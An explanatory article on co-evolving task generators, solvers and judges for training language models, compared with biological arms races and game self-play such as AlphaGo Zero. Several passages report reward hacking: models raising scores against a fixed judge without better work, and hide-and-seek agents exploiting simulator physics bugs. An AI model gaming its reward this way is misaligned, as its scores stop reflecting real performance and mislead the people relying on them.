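# Co-evolving tasks and evaluators with AI models, in games and beyond them

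## Tasks, models and judges that improve against one another

In co-evolution, two or more parties adapt to each other, so each one's success depends on how the others have changed. Biologists use the word for pairs such as predators and prey. In artificial intelligence, it refers to methods for training and testing models in which the tasks, and sometimes the judge that scores the model's work, change as the model improves. These methods first succeeded in board games, because a game-playing program can play against copies of itself. In 2025 and 2026, researchers built many similar systems for language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore answer questions, write code and follow instructions.

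### Why fixed tests and fixed judges wear out

Developers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a model's score as an S-shaped function of its ability. Weak models all score near zero or the rate expected from guessing, while very strong models all score near 100%. A better model gets a noticeably better score only in the range between, and models now move through that range quickly.

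*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured how common benchmark saturation is. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the leading models' scores differ by no more than statistical noise and are close to the highest level that seems reachable. Its index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in their scores, and 29 of the 60 text benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. The index can also be high when all the leading models are stuck at a low score, so some of the 29 may be tests that are still too hard for every model. Keeping test questions secret made no measurable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did this, too few to establish whether it helps.

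A fixed judge has a related weakness. When no program can check an answer, developers often use a second model to score it. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a frozen judge can push a model only toward distinctions the judge can already make. Once the model's answers pass that level, the judge rates them all equally good and training stalls. The model may also learn to raise its score without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, lists reward hacking among the recurring failures of models that grade themselves.

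The proposed remedy is to let the fixed parts adapt. A generator (also called a proposer or challenger) invents tasks, a solver attempts them, and a judge scores the attempts. The generator earns reward for tasks that are difficult for the current solver, and the solver earns reward for doing them well. As the solver improves, old tasks stop earning the generator reward, so it has to invent new ones. A single model can play several of these roles, and the judge can be as simple as a calculator.

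Systems differ in which roles change. In J-Zero, the task generator, solver and judge all do. *SCOPE* (2026) trains the generator and solver but uses a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. The judge writes a rubric for each task from a source document, scores the solver's answers against that rubric, and rejects tasks that are ambiguous or have no basis in the document.

### One round of the loop

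In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) started with a single language model and used it as both generator and solver. It had about three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what a model writes. The only human input was a prompt asking for a three-digit arithmetic problem, and an early response was 563 + 247 − 189.

The solver then makes several attempts at the problem, called rollouts. Because a language model chooses its words partly at random, rollouts can take different routes and end in different answers. Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts end in 621, which is correct, and the other four end in various wrong numbers. The loop has no answer key, so the judge is a vote in which the most common answer counts as right. Each rollout that matches it earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.

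The generator also earns a reward, which is 1 if the solver's 16 answers partly agreed. The reward is 0 if all 16 agreed, which suggests that the problem was too easy, or if all 16 differed, which suggests that it was too hard. A training step then adjusts the model using both sets of rewards, so the next round begins with a slightly different generator and solver.

By the tenth step the generator was producing problems such as 673 − 145 + 98 × 2 ÷ 7, and by the twentieth, 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. On a separate test of 4,096 three-digit multiplications, the model's accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8%. Some of this gain probably came from better formatting of answers, since a comparison run that rewarded format reached 82.6%. On linear equations, the format reward accounts for most of the gain, raising accuracy from 44% to 55.3%, compared with 60% for the full method.

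The twentieth-step problem also shows how a generator can be rewarded for the wrong reason. The answer is not a whole number (384 ÷ 104 is about 3.69), so two attempts with the same correct arithmetic can give different answers if they round differently. Under the vote, that disagreement would count as difficulty.

### How rewards change a model

The training step in this example is a form of reinforcement learning. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the standard setup, in which a learner observes a situation, produces an action, and receives a reward, a number indicating how good the action was. The learner tries to find the actions that lead to the most reward. Unlike in supervised learning, it is never shown the correct action. For a language model, the situation is the task and the action is the written answer. Training changes the model's parameters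 so that highly rewarded answers become more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. The reward can come from a program, a vote, or a reward model, which is a model trained to score an answer to a given task.

A reward of 1 means little until one knows what the model usually earns on that task. Many current systems find out by comparing attempts within a group. They sample several answers to the same task and give each one an "advantage", which sets the direction and strength of the update:

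$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $\bar{R}$ is the average reward in the group, and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. In practice, programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In the example with 12 successes out of 16, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73, so training pushes against each failure three times as hard as it pushes toward each success.

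Suppose that all 16 attempts succeed. The average score is 1, every attempt's score equals the average, and every advantage is zero. If all 16 fail, the average is 0 and the advantages are again zero. *F-GRPO* (2026) notes that the group gives no learning signal in either case.

How often this happens depends on the solve rate, the share of the solver's attempts at a task that succeed. If the solve rate is $p$ and a group has $G$ attempts, the chance that all of them earn the same reward is, as *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) sets out,

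$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With 16 attempts and a solve rate of 50%, the chance that all the attempts have the same result is about 3 in 100,000. At 90% it is 19%, and at 99% it is 85%. The figures are the same for solve rates of 10% and 1%, except that the attempts all fail instead of all succeeding. A fixed set of training tasks therefore becomes less useful as the model masters it. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that, in practice, the share of tasks on which every attempt succeeds grows during training, which shrinks the effective amount of data. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows, for a slightly simplified version of the update, that the signal is strongest when about half the attempts succeed. The basic argument for a generator is that the solver's range moves, so something has to keep supplying tasks near the middle of it.

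### Scores from comparisons

In arithmetic each attempt is right or wrong. Often the only available evidence is a comparison: this player beat that one, or this essay is better than that one. The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry, whose names it carries, rediscovered it in 1952. It gives each player a strength $\theta$, and the chance that $i$ beats $j$ depends only on the difference between their strengths:

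$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and not the standard deviation above. Equal strengths give each side a 50% chance. A difference of 1 gives the stronger side a chance of about 73%, and a difference of 2.3 about 91%.

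The Elo ratings used in chess apply the same idea on a different scale. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which ranks AI models by playing the artifacts they build against each other, equates a gap of 400 Elo points with odds of 10 to 1. Predictions depend only on the gaps between ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating would leave them unchanged. A rating therefore describes a player's standing within a particular pool, not ability on an absolute scale.

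The formula can also train a judge. Chu and colleagues collect pairs of answers to the same task in which one answer should be better than the other. Writing $J$ for the judge's score, $y^+$ for the better answer and $y^-$ for the worse, they adjust the judge to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\big(J(y^+) - J(y^-)\big)$$

This quantity is close to zero when the judge scores the better answer far above the worse one, and large when it scores the worse answer higher. In effect, the judge scores answers as if they were players in a tournament.

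### Playing the same role, or different ones

Self-play means training a model against current or past copies of itself. In symmetric self-play, the copies have the same role, like two chess players. In asymmetric self-play, one side sets tasks and the other solves them, as in the arithmetic example.

The symmetric kind is much older. In 1959, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, by Arthur Samuel, reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better than the person who had programmed it. In part of this work, Samuel used two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its formula for scoring positions after every move, while Beta kept the same formula for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula, so the opponent improved along with the learner. TD-Gammon, Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s, used one neural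 network to choose the moves for both sides, starting from random play. After 200,000 games against itself, a version that was given only the raw board position played about as well as Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. A later version, with some expert concepts built in, lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. AlphaGo Zero later used the same approach to reach superhuman strength in Go.

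*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) introduced asymmetric self-play in its present form. It gives one agent two "minds", Alice and Bob. Alice carries out a series of actions in a simulated world, and Bob must then repeat or undo them. Bob loses reward for each step taken. Alice earns reward in proportion to $t_B - t_A$, the number of extra steps Bob needed, with a minimum of zero. Alice's own steps reduce this reward, so Alice does best by finding the simplest tasks that Bob cannot yet complete. In one experiment, on a corridor of 25 positions, an Alice that moved at random helped Bob at first but then held Bob back, because random movement never produced a long journey to practice on. The Alice that learned went on to set harder tasks.

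### What the loop is for, and whether anyone can check the answers

All of these systems use co-evolution to train better solvers, but it can also be used for testing. In that case, the models stay fixed while the tasks or opponents change so that the test can still distinguish between them. People already make such changes by hand. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that publishes a widely used index of model ability, released a new version of the index in October 2026. It dropped three benchmarks, added two and revised three, one of them by removing questions that had become too easy. An automated test would make these kinds of changes continuously.

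Some badly made tasks are acceptable in training if the solver still improves on an independent test. But when tasks are used to test models, a badly made one can rank the wrong model first, and changing the tasks makes this year's scores hard to compare with last year's.

The other large difference between systems is whether they work in checkable or open-ended domains. In a checkable domain, such as formal proof or code with tests, a program can decide whether an answer is right. An open-ended domain, such as essays, advice or research proposals, has no mechanical test of success. Even in a checkable domain, a loop may not use a reliable check. The solver's own majority vote marked the arithmetic problems above, although a calculator could have done so. Among the systems that *Learning What to Practice* (2026) reviews, Absolute Zero gets its answers by running code, Agent0 takes a majority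 vote, and SPICE draws questions and reference answers from documents.

Chen, Wang and Qu find that training on self-generated data works where answers can be checked and degrades where they cannot. Samuel anticipated this difficulty in 1959. Checkers suited his experiments partly because it has a definite goal and definite rules, but he wrote that many economically important problems do not have such rules.

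## Why arms races in nature keep selection going, and when they stop

Natural selection has no goal, unlike checkers, yet predators and prey, or parasites and hosts, can keep evolving in response to one another for millions of years. Biologists can explain much of why this happens, and they have also documented many cases where it stops.

### When a trait stops mattering

A trait is under selection only while differences in it change survival or reproduction. Suppose the rabbits in a field vary in speed and pass their speed on to their young. If foxes catch the slower rabbits more often, the next generation will be faster on average. If every rabbit can outrun every fox, slow rabbits survive as often as fast ones and the average speed stays the same.

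The logistic formula from the Bradley–Terry model can put numbers on this. Let $x$ be a prey animal's speed and $y$ the predator's, in arbitrary units, and suppose that the prey's chance of surviving an encounter is

$$P(\text{survive}) = \sigma(x - y)$$

where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function.

| Prey's lead, $x - y$ | Chance of survival | Chance with one more unit of speed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
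| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

When predators and prey are equally fast, one more unit of speed raises the prey's chance of survival from 0.50 to 0.73. For prey that are already four units faster, the same unit adds only about 0.01, and needing more food to sustain a faster body may reduce their chance of survival by more than that. If the predators then catch up by gaining four units, the next unit of speed again adds 0.23.

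Selection is strong in the last row, because it depends on how well an animal does relative to others of its kind, and here the faster animal survives about 2.6 times as often as its neighbors. But prey this far behind may die out before they can catch up, since about 98 of every 100 encounters kill them. A language model isn't eliminated when it fails every attempt at a task, but under GRPO it learns nothing from that task.

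A species' environment includes other species, which also evolve, so each adaptation in one can change which form is best for another. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) describes an older view of evolution as a kind of hill climbing, in which biologists expected a species to approach the best available form and stay there until conditions changed. They expected this because the physical environment usually changes slowly compared with the organisms living in it.

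### The Red Queen and the fossil record

In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen made this the basis of a general theory, the Red Queen hypothesis. It holds that conflict with other living things drives evolution more than changes in the physical environment do.

The theory was meant to explain a pattern in fossils. According to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*, Van Valen used data on how long 25,000 taxonomic groups had lasted, and argued that extinction rates had stayed constant over very long periods. In symbols, if $N_0$ related groups exist at the start, the number left after time $t$ is

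$$N(t) = N_0 e^{-\delta t}$$

where $\delta$ is the rate of extinction. This gives a straight line when the number of survivors is on a logarithmic scale. If half of the genera in some family die out within 10 million years, about half of the remainder die out in the next 10 million. Van Valen, in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*, later added that the rate differs from one kind of organism to another. What stays constant is the rate within an ecologically similar set.

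This result is strange if evolution steadily improves the fit between organisms and their surroundings, because a genus that has had 50 million years to adapt should then be safer than a new one. Van Valen argued that its competitors, predators and parasites also adapt, so its surroundings keep getting worse and its chances of survival stay about the same. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that she has to run as fast as she can just to stay where she is.

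The fossil law has not held up as well as the idea behind it. Brockhurst and colleagues call the law controversial and note that other researchers have questioned the strength of the fossil evidence. Even a perfectly constant extinction rate would not reveal its cause, because any hazard that strikes old and new groups equally often would produce one. But Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, find good justification for the argument that most of the challenges organisms must adapt to come from interactions over limited local resources. The most direct evidence for the mechanism comes from particular pairs of species.

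### The rabbit's life and the fox's dinner

Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, describe how adaptations can escalate. An adaptation in predators changes the selection pressure on their prey, and the prey's counter-adaptation then changes the pressure on the predators. If this continues, it can become a runaway "arms race". Like self-play, these races can be symmetric or asymmetric. Trees that grow taller to reach the light all compete in the same way, whereas a cuckoo and the bird whose nest it lays in play different roles.

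In an asymmetric race, selection may push harder on one side. Dawkins and Krebs's best-known example is the life-dinner principle, which says that the rabbit runs faster than the fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. Losing a race kills the rabbit, but the fox may still breed before it starves. All else being equal, prey should therefore evolve faster than their predators and stay ahead. Specialization also matters, because a predator that hunts a single kind of prey is more likely to match that prey's defenses than one that hunts many kinds (Wadhawan, 2013, *Evolutionary arms races and life*).

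The life-dinner principle is intuitive, but McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, found that it had received little mathematical scrutiny. In their first model, $N_y$ predators each attack one of $N_x$ prey at a rate $a$, and a share $p$ of attacks succeed. Prey also die of other causes at a rate $\mu_x$, and predators at a rate $\mu_y$. On top of that, predators starve at a rate $b/(ap)$, so a small $b$ means that they can survive many failed hunts. The strength of selection is the proportional gain in lifespan from a small improvement in $p$, where an improvement means a lower $p$ for prey and a higher one for predators. Selection is stronger on the prey only when

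$$b < (ap)^2 \cdot \frac{N_y}{N_x} \cdot \frac{\mu_y}{\mu_x}$$

This condition reflects the life-dinner principle, since it is easier to meet when $b$ is small. But prey usually outnumber their predators, which makes the right-hand side smaller. If there are ten times as many prey per predator, $b$ has to be ten times lower. A rabbit may seldom meet a fox, whereas a fox has to deal with rabbits all its life. Biologists call this the rare-enemy principle, and it can easily outweigh the life-dinner principle. If only foxes kill rabbits and only starvation kills foxes, selection is equally strong on both.

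In a second model, McLean and colleagues let the running speeds of both species evolve. A capture rate of 0.5 means neither side is ahead. In some runs the predators became so fast that every attack succeeded, but often the capture rate settled at a stable value between 0 and 1. Either side could end up ahead, and it was not always the one with shorter generations. The stakes of a single encounter are therefore a poor predictor of which side will win a race.

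This balance also affects how long a race can last. Brockhurst and colleagues expect co-evolution to continue mainly where selection is about equally strong on both sides. Most parasites and hosts meet that condition, but many predators and prey do not. Prey that can injure or poison a predator are an exception, because the predator then risks more than losing a meal.

### Escalating, or taking turns

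Rough-skinned newts are prey of this kind. Their skin contains tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks channels in nerve cells. Some populations of garter snakes have mutations that change the shape of these channels so that the poison binds poorly, which lets the snakes eat the newts. Resistant snakes select for more poisonous newts, which in turn select for more resistant snakes. Some newts now carry far more poison than is needed to kill any other predator. The newts are more poisonous and the snakes more resistant where the two species live together than where they live apart. An arms race would produce this pattern, although comparing places cannot show the order of the changes.

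Brockhurst and colleagues classify the newts and snakes as escalation, in which each side does better by exceeding the other on a single scale. They distinguish this from fluctuating selection, in which a parasite has to match its host's type. If most hosts are type 1, parasites that can infect type 1 spread, those hosts become less common, and type 2 hosts take their place. Parasites that infect type 2 then spread, and type 1, now rare and relatively safe, can recover. *Antibiotic-driven escape of host in a parasite-induced Red Queen dynamics* calls this kind of co-evolution "winnerless". Both populations keep changing, but the hosts after a thousand generations may be no more resistant overall than the first ones.

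Fluctuating selection occurs in the wild. Dybdahl and Lively, in *Host-Parasite Coevolution* (1998), followed asexual clones of a New Zealand snail and its parasitic worms for five years, and found evidence that rare types have an advantage and that selection by parasites lags behind changes in the hosts. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Reveals 70 Million Years of Host-Parasite Genetic Arms Race* (2024) describes University of Basel research that found that cycles of host and parasite adaptation can continue uninterrupted for many millions of years.

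In a third possibility, which Brockhurst and colleagues call a chase, the host or prey escapes by changing in some new way, and its enemy evolves toward the new form. Their example is the lodgepole pine and the crossbill, a bird that eats the pine's seeds. The shapes of the cones and the birds' bills vary together from place to place. Unlike escalation on a single scale, a chase can go in many directions.

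A time-shift experiment can distinguish escalation from fluctuating selection by testing one side against opponents from its own past, present and future. If parasites are escalating, those from the future should infect today's hosts best and those from the past worst. If selection is fluctuating, with types taking turns, parasites should do best against hosts from roughly their own time. Bacteria suit these experiments because laboratories can freeze them and revive them later. Buckling and Rainey (2002) grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* with a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, and regularly transferred the culture to a fresh flask. As escalation predicts, phages from two transfers earlier infected the bacteria less well than contemporary phages did, and phages from two transfers later infected them better.

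Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues (2007), in *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment*, got a different result from a Belgian pond. The water flea *Daphnia magna* and one of its bacterial parasites both leave dormant stages in the mud, so each layer preserves a sample of both populations. The researchers cut two mud cores into 2-centimeter slices, each covering about two to four years, with the oldest dating back as much as 39 years. They hatched water fleas from the slices and exposed them to parasites from the layer below, the same layer and the layer above.

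Parasites from the same layer as the water fleas infected an average of 65% of them, compared with 55% for parasites from the past and 57% for those from the future. Contemporary parasites did better than past ones in 10 of the 13 comparisons and better than future ones in 11. The lower infection rate for future parasites is hard to explain by simple escalation but fits fluctuating selection. The evidence is not especially strong, because the overall effect was on the border of statistical significance ($P = 0.05$). The effect was clearer in the experiment with three parasite samples per layer, while the experiment with one sample per layer found no significant overall effect.

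An experimenter who samples too coarsely can also miss the cycle or misread it. Each slice of mud may contain 10 to 20 generations of water fleas. In Decaestecker and colleagues' computer model of the cycle, parasites from the near future were the most infective when the model tracked individual generations. When it averaged over about as many generations as a slice contains, contemporary parasites were the most infective, as in the experiment.

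Decaestecker and colleagues also looked for a long-term trend and found no net change in the parasites' ability to infect the water fleas of their own time. Over the same period, though, the parasites came to produce more spores and to reduce their hosts' fertility more. Because infectivity cycled while the other two traits increased steadily, whether the parasites had "progressed" depends on which trait one measures. The same difficulty arises in measuring progress between generations of AI models.

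### Holding one side still

If an adapting enemy speeds up evolution, a species should change more slowly against one that stays the same. Paterson and colleagues tested this with *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and its phage in *Antagonistic coevolution accelerates molecular evolution* (2010). As *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* explains, one set of phages evolved against bacteria that could not adapt, because the researchers supplied fresh bacteria from a frozen ancestral stock at each transfer. In the other set, they moved 1% of the mixed culture to a new flask every 48 hours, so the bacteria and phages evolved together.

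The phages' genes changed significantly faster when the bacteria could also evolve. Phage populations that started out the same also grew much further apart genetically, and these differences correlated with the range of bacteria they could infect. The genes that changed fastest were those involved in infection, where pressure from a changing host should have the most effect. Nair, Vasse and colleagues (2019), in *Bacterial predator-prey coevolution accelerates genome evolution and selects on virulence-associated prey defences*, found that molecular evolution also sped up when bacterial predators and their bacterial prey evolved together, so the result does not seem peculiar to phages and their hosts.

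The Paterson experiment is the closest biological parallel to comparing a fixed set of training tasks with a generator that adapts. It supports the claim that an adapting opponent sustains genetic change. But rapid genetic change does not necessarily mean rapid improvement, because populations that merely take turns gaining the advantage also change genetically.

### How races end

Early laboratory races between bacteria and phages were short. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* describes experiments, mostly with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, that lasted only 0.5 to 1.5 cycles, where a full cycle is a new defense followed by a new way around it. The races stopped when the bacteria evolved resistance that the phages could not overcome. The biologists Lenski and Levin blamed an imbalance in what the two sides could evolve. A phage has to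 attach to a particular molecule on the surface of a bacterium, and many different mutations can alter or remove that molecule. A phage with nothing to attach to has no partial successes for selection to build on. Researchers who simulate evolution on computers have met the same problem and call it disengagement.

The drawbacks of a trait can also end escalation. Garter snakes with high resistance to newt poison crawl more slowly than others, which makes them easier to catch. Once further resistance harms the snakes more than it helps them, selection no longer favors it. In one long experiment that Brockhurst and colleagues review, *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and its phage escalated at first, but the drawbacks of resistance built up until the bacteria could no longer respond in the same way. Fluctuating selection then took over. New types kept replacing old ones, but overall resistance and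 infectivity stopped rising. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance has greater drawbacks, the same pair showed fluctuating selection from the start.

An arms race may even reverse for a while. In some places the newts' poison and the snakes' resistance do not match, which Brockhurst and colleagues see as a possible sign that one of these races is de-escalating. They point to similar signs in wild parsnips and the webworms that eat them, but add that de-escalation is less well documented than escalation.

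An arms race can also end in extinction. A parasite may wipe out its host and disappear with it, or the host may get rid of the parasite. Dawkins and Krebs thought that a runaway race might itself hasten a lineage's extinction, according to Evilutionary Biologist's *This Week's Citation Classic* (2008). Two species that compete for the same food may also evolve to eat different things, which weakens the competition and the selection it caused.

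When one arms race ends, selection can continue in the wider community, partly because there are many other species to meet. A parasite that moves to a new host species is poorly adapted to its new surroundings, and the host has no specific defenses against it. Brockhurst and colleagues expect selection on both to be especially strong at this stage.

### The court jester

Some biologists think the Red Queen hypothesis explains less evolutionary change than is often claimed. Under the court jester hypothesis, which Anthony Barnosky proposed in 2001, major evolutionary change rarely happens except in response to unpredictable changes in the physical world, such as shifts in climate. The five great mass extinctions are hard to attribute to gradual co-evolution, and the weakness of Van Valen's fossil law also counts in favor of this hypothesis.

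The usual reply is that the two hypotheses apply at different scales. Conflict between species may dominate over short periods and within particular communities, while climate and geology dominate over millions of years and across whole continents. The phage experiments support the claim about conflict between species, since evolution was faster when the bacteria could adapt, which was the only planned difference. Van Valen also allowed for both causes, writing that the Red Queen "does not need changes in the physical environment" but can accommodate them.

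Physical conditions can also help determine whether an arms race gets going. In *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps*, researchers moved bacteria and phages back and forth between rich and poor growth media. Rapid switching held back escalation by making it harder for a useful mutation to spread through a whole population.

### Survival as the judge

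No one has to score these contests, because reproduction is itself the measure of success. A water flea parasite, for example, can produce spores only after infecting a host. It therefore cannot do what a language model does when it hacks its reward, which is to get a high score while failing at what the score was meant to measure.

Arms races in nature have produced extremely poisonous newts, slower snakes and parasites that do more damage to their hosts, but none of these was anyone's goal. People who build a co-evolving system do have a goal, such as correct proofs or useful advice. They therefore need a judge that rewards progress toward it, and unlike survival, that judge can be mistaken.

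## What games supply to self-play, and which parts other domains lack

In a board game, the judge comes with the rules. When a game of Go ends, a program can work out the winner in a fraction of a second, and nothing the players do afterward can change the result. Games have other properties that make self-play work, and a developer who wants to copy it elsewhere should check for each of them:

- The rules decide every result at almost no cost, and the players cannot influence the decision.
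- A copy of the player is always an opponent of equal strength.
- Winning is the whole goal, so the score leaves out nothing that matters.
- Every position that legal moves can reach is a valid task, with no ambiguity about what would count as success.
- The program can compute exactly where any move leads, so it can look ahead before choosing.

An equally skilled opponent keeps the learner's success rate near one-half, where the training signal is strongest. This balance holds without adjustment because the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner.

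### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, had all five. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started with a neural network with random parameters and gave it no human games to learn from. The network takes a board position and outputs a list $p$ of probabilities, one for each possible move, and a number $v$ that predicts the result, where +1 is a win for the player about to move and −1 is a loss.

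Before each move, the program searches. It runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position $s$ and repeatedly picks the move $a$ with the highest value of $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$. Here $Q$ is the average of the network's predictions for the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, and $U$ is a bonus for moves that deserve more attention:

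$$U(s,a) = k\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$P$ is the probability the network first gave the move, $N$ is the number of times the simulations have tried it, and $k$ is a constant. Suppose the network gave one move a probability of 0.40 and the simulations have tried it 99 times, while an untried move has a probability of 0.05. The untried move's bonus is 12.5 times as large, so the search will probably try it soon unless the other move's average is much better. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. After the last simulation, the program converts the visit counts into new move probabilities, $\pi$, which usually favor much stronger moves than $p$ did.

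The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules supply the result $z$, which is +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term brings the predicted result closer to the real one. The second brings the network's move probabilities closer to those the search produced, and the third keeps the parameters small. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it replaces the previous best and generates the next games.

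The search gives the network something better than its own output to imitate. In the final version, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. Each time the network learns some of what the search found, the next search starts from better guesses and finds stronger moves.

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for months before beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had first trained on human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted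 professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

AlphaGo Zero received some knowledge from people, most importantly a perfect copy of the rules. Silver and colleagues had to choose which scoring rules to use, because human conventions are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries. For the training games, they used a mechanical alternative called Tromp–Taylor scoring. They describe their approach as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both can see the whole board.

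### What the minimax theorem guarantees

A theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928 gives a reason to expect that, in two-player zero-sum games, a player who learns only from copies of itself will become good at more than beating those copies.

In this example, a penalty kicker in soccer shoots better to the left than to the right. The table gives the chance of scoring, with left and right from the kicker's point of view.

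| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | 50% | 100% |
| Kicker shoots right | 100% | 0% |

A kicker who always shoots left will score only half the time once the keeper notices. A kicker who shoots left two-thirds of the time, at random, scores with probability 2/3 whichever way the keeper dives. A keeper who dives left two-thirds of the time likewise holds every kicker to 2/3. The theorem states that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a value:

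$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the two players' strategies, which may involve chance, and $u$ is the first player's average payoff. If the players alternate sides and a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the value is 0. A player with a minimax strategy then at least breaks even, on average, against every opponent, including those it has never met.

Self-play pushes toward a minimax strategy because each copy learns to punish the other's habits. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) notes that idealized versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium strategies are minimax strategies. Simpler versions can cycle when strategies beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors.

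A strategy with this guarantee may not win as much as possible against a weak opponent. Against a keeper who always dives right, the two-thirds kicker scores only 2/3 of the time, although a kicker who always shot left would never miss. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes a similar point about DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego and occasionally lost to much weaker programs. Some of those programs took large risks that usually failed but sometimes succeeded, and DeepNash might still lose to them occasionally even if it reached an exact equilibrium.

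With three players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects the player who uses it. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them. If all three choose at random, each breaks even on average and none can do better by changing strategy alone. But if the other two always choose heads, a player who still chooses at random differs from them half the time and loses an average of 1 per round.

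Self-play has a different problem when the players share interests. Two drivers are in equilibrium if both always keep left or both always keep right. Copies trained together could settle on either convention and drive safely with each other, but crash into a driver who learned the other one. Writing an essay or giving advice is closer to this case than to Go, because the writer and reader both gain if it goes well, and a convention that suits one model's copies may not suit people.

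### Hide-and-seek and the flaws in its simulator

The only goal of AlphaGo Zero was to win, but researchers sometimes use a game to produce something else. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) tested whether competition could lead simulated agents to use tools. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps, and the agents could push objects or lock them in place. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game. After that, the hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. The agents received no reward for using boxes or ramps.

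| Games played | Side | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Both | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock it |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Use a ramp to get over the walls |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
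| About 458 million | Hiders | Lock every box before building |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps away. Box surfing, their name for riding a box, worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along while standing on a box and gripping it.

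Other tricks depended on errors in the simulated physics. Packt Hub lists hiders that forced ramps out of the arena and seekers that ran a ramp into a wall at an angle that launched them into the air. In versions with no penalty for leaving the arena, hiders occasionally ran off with a box. All these tricks earned full reward, because the simulator's calculations were the only rules the agents had. Go's rules define the game, but a simulator only approximates the world its designers have in mind, and an agent that plays hundreds of millions of games is likely to find places where the two differ.

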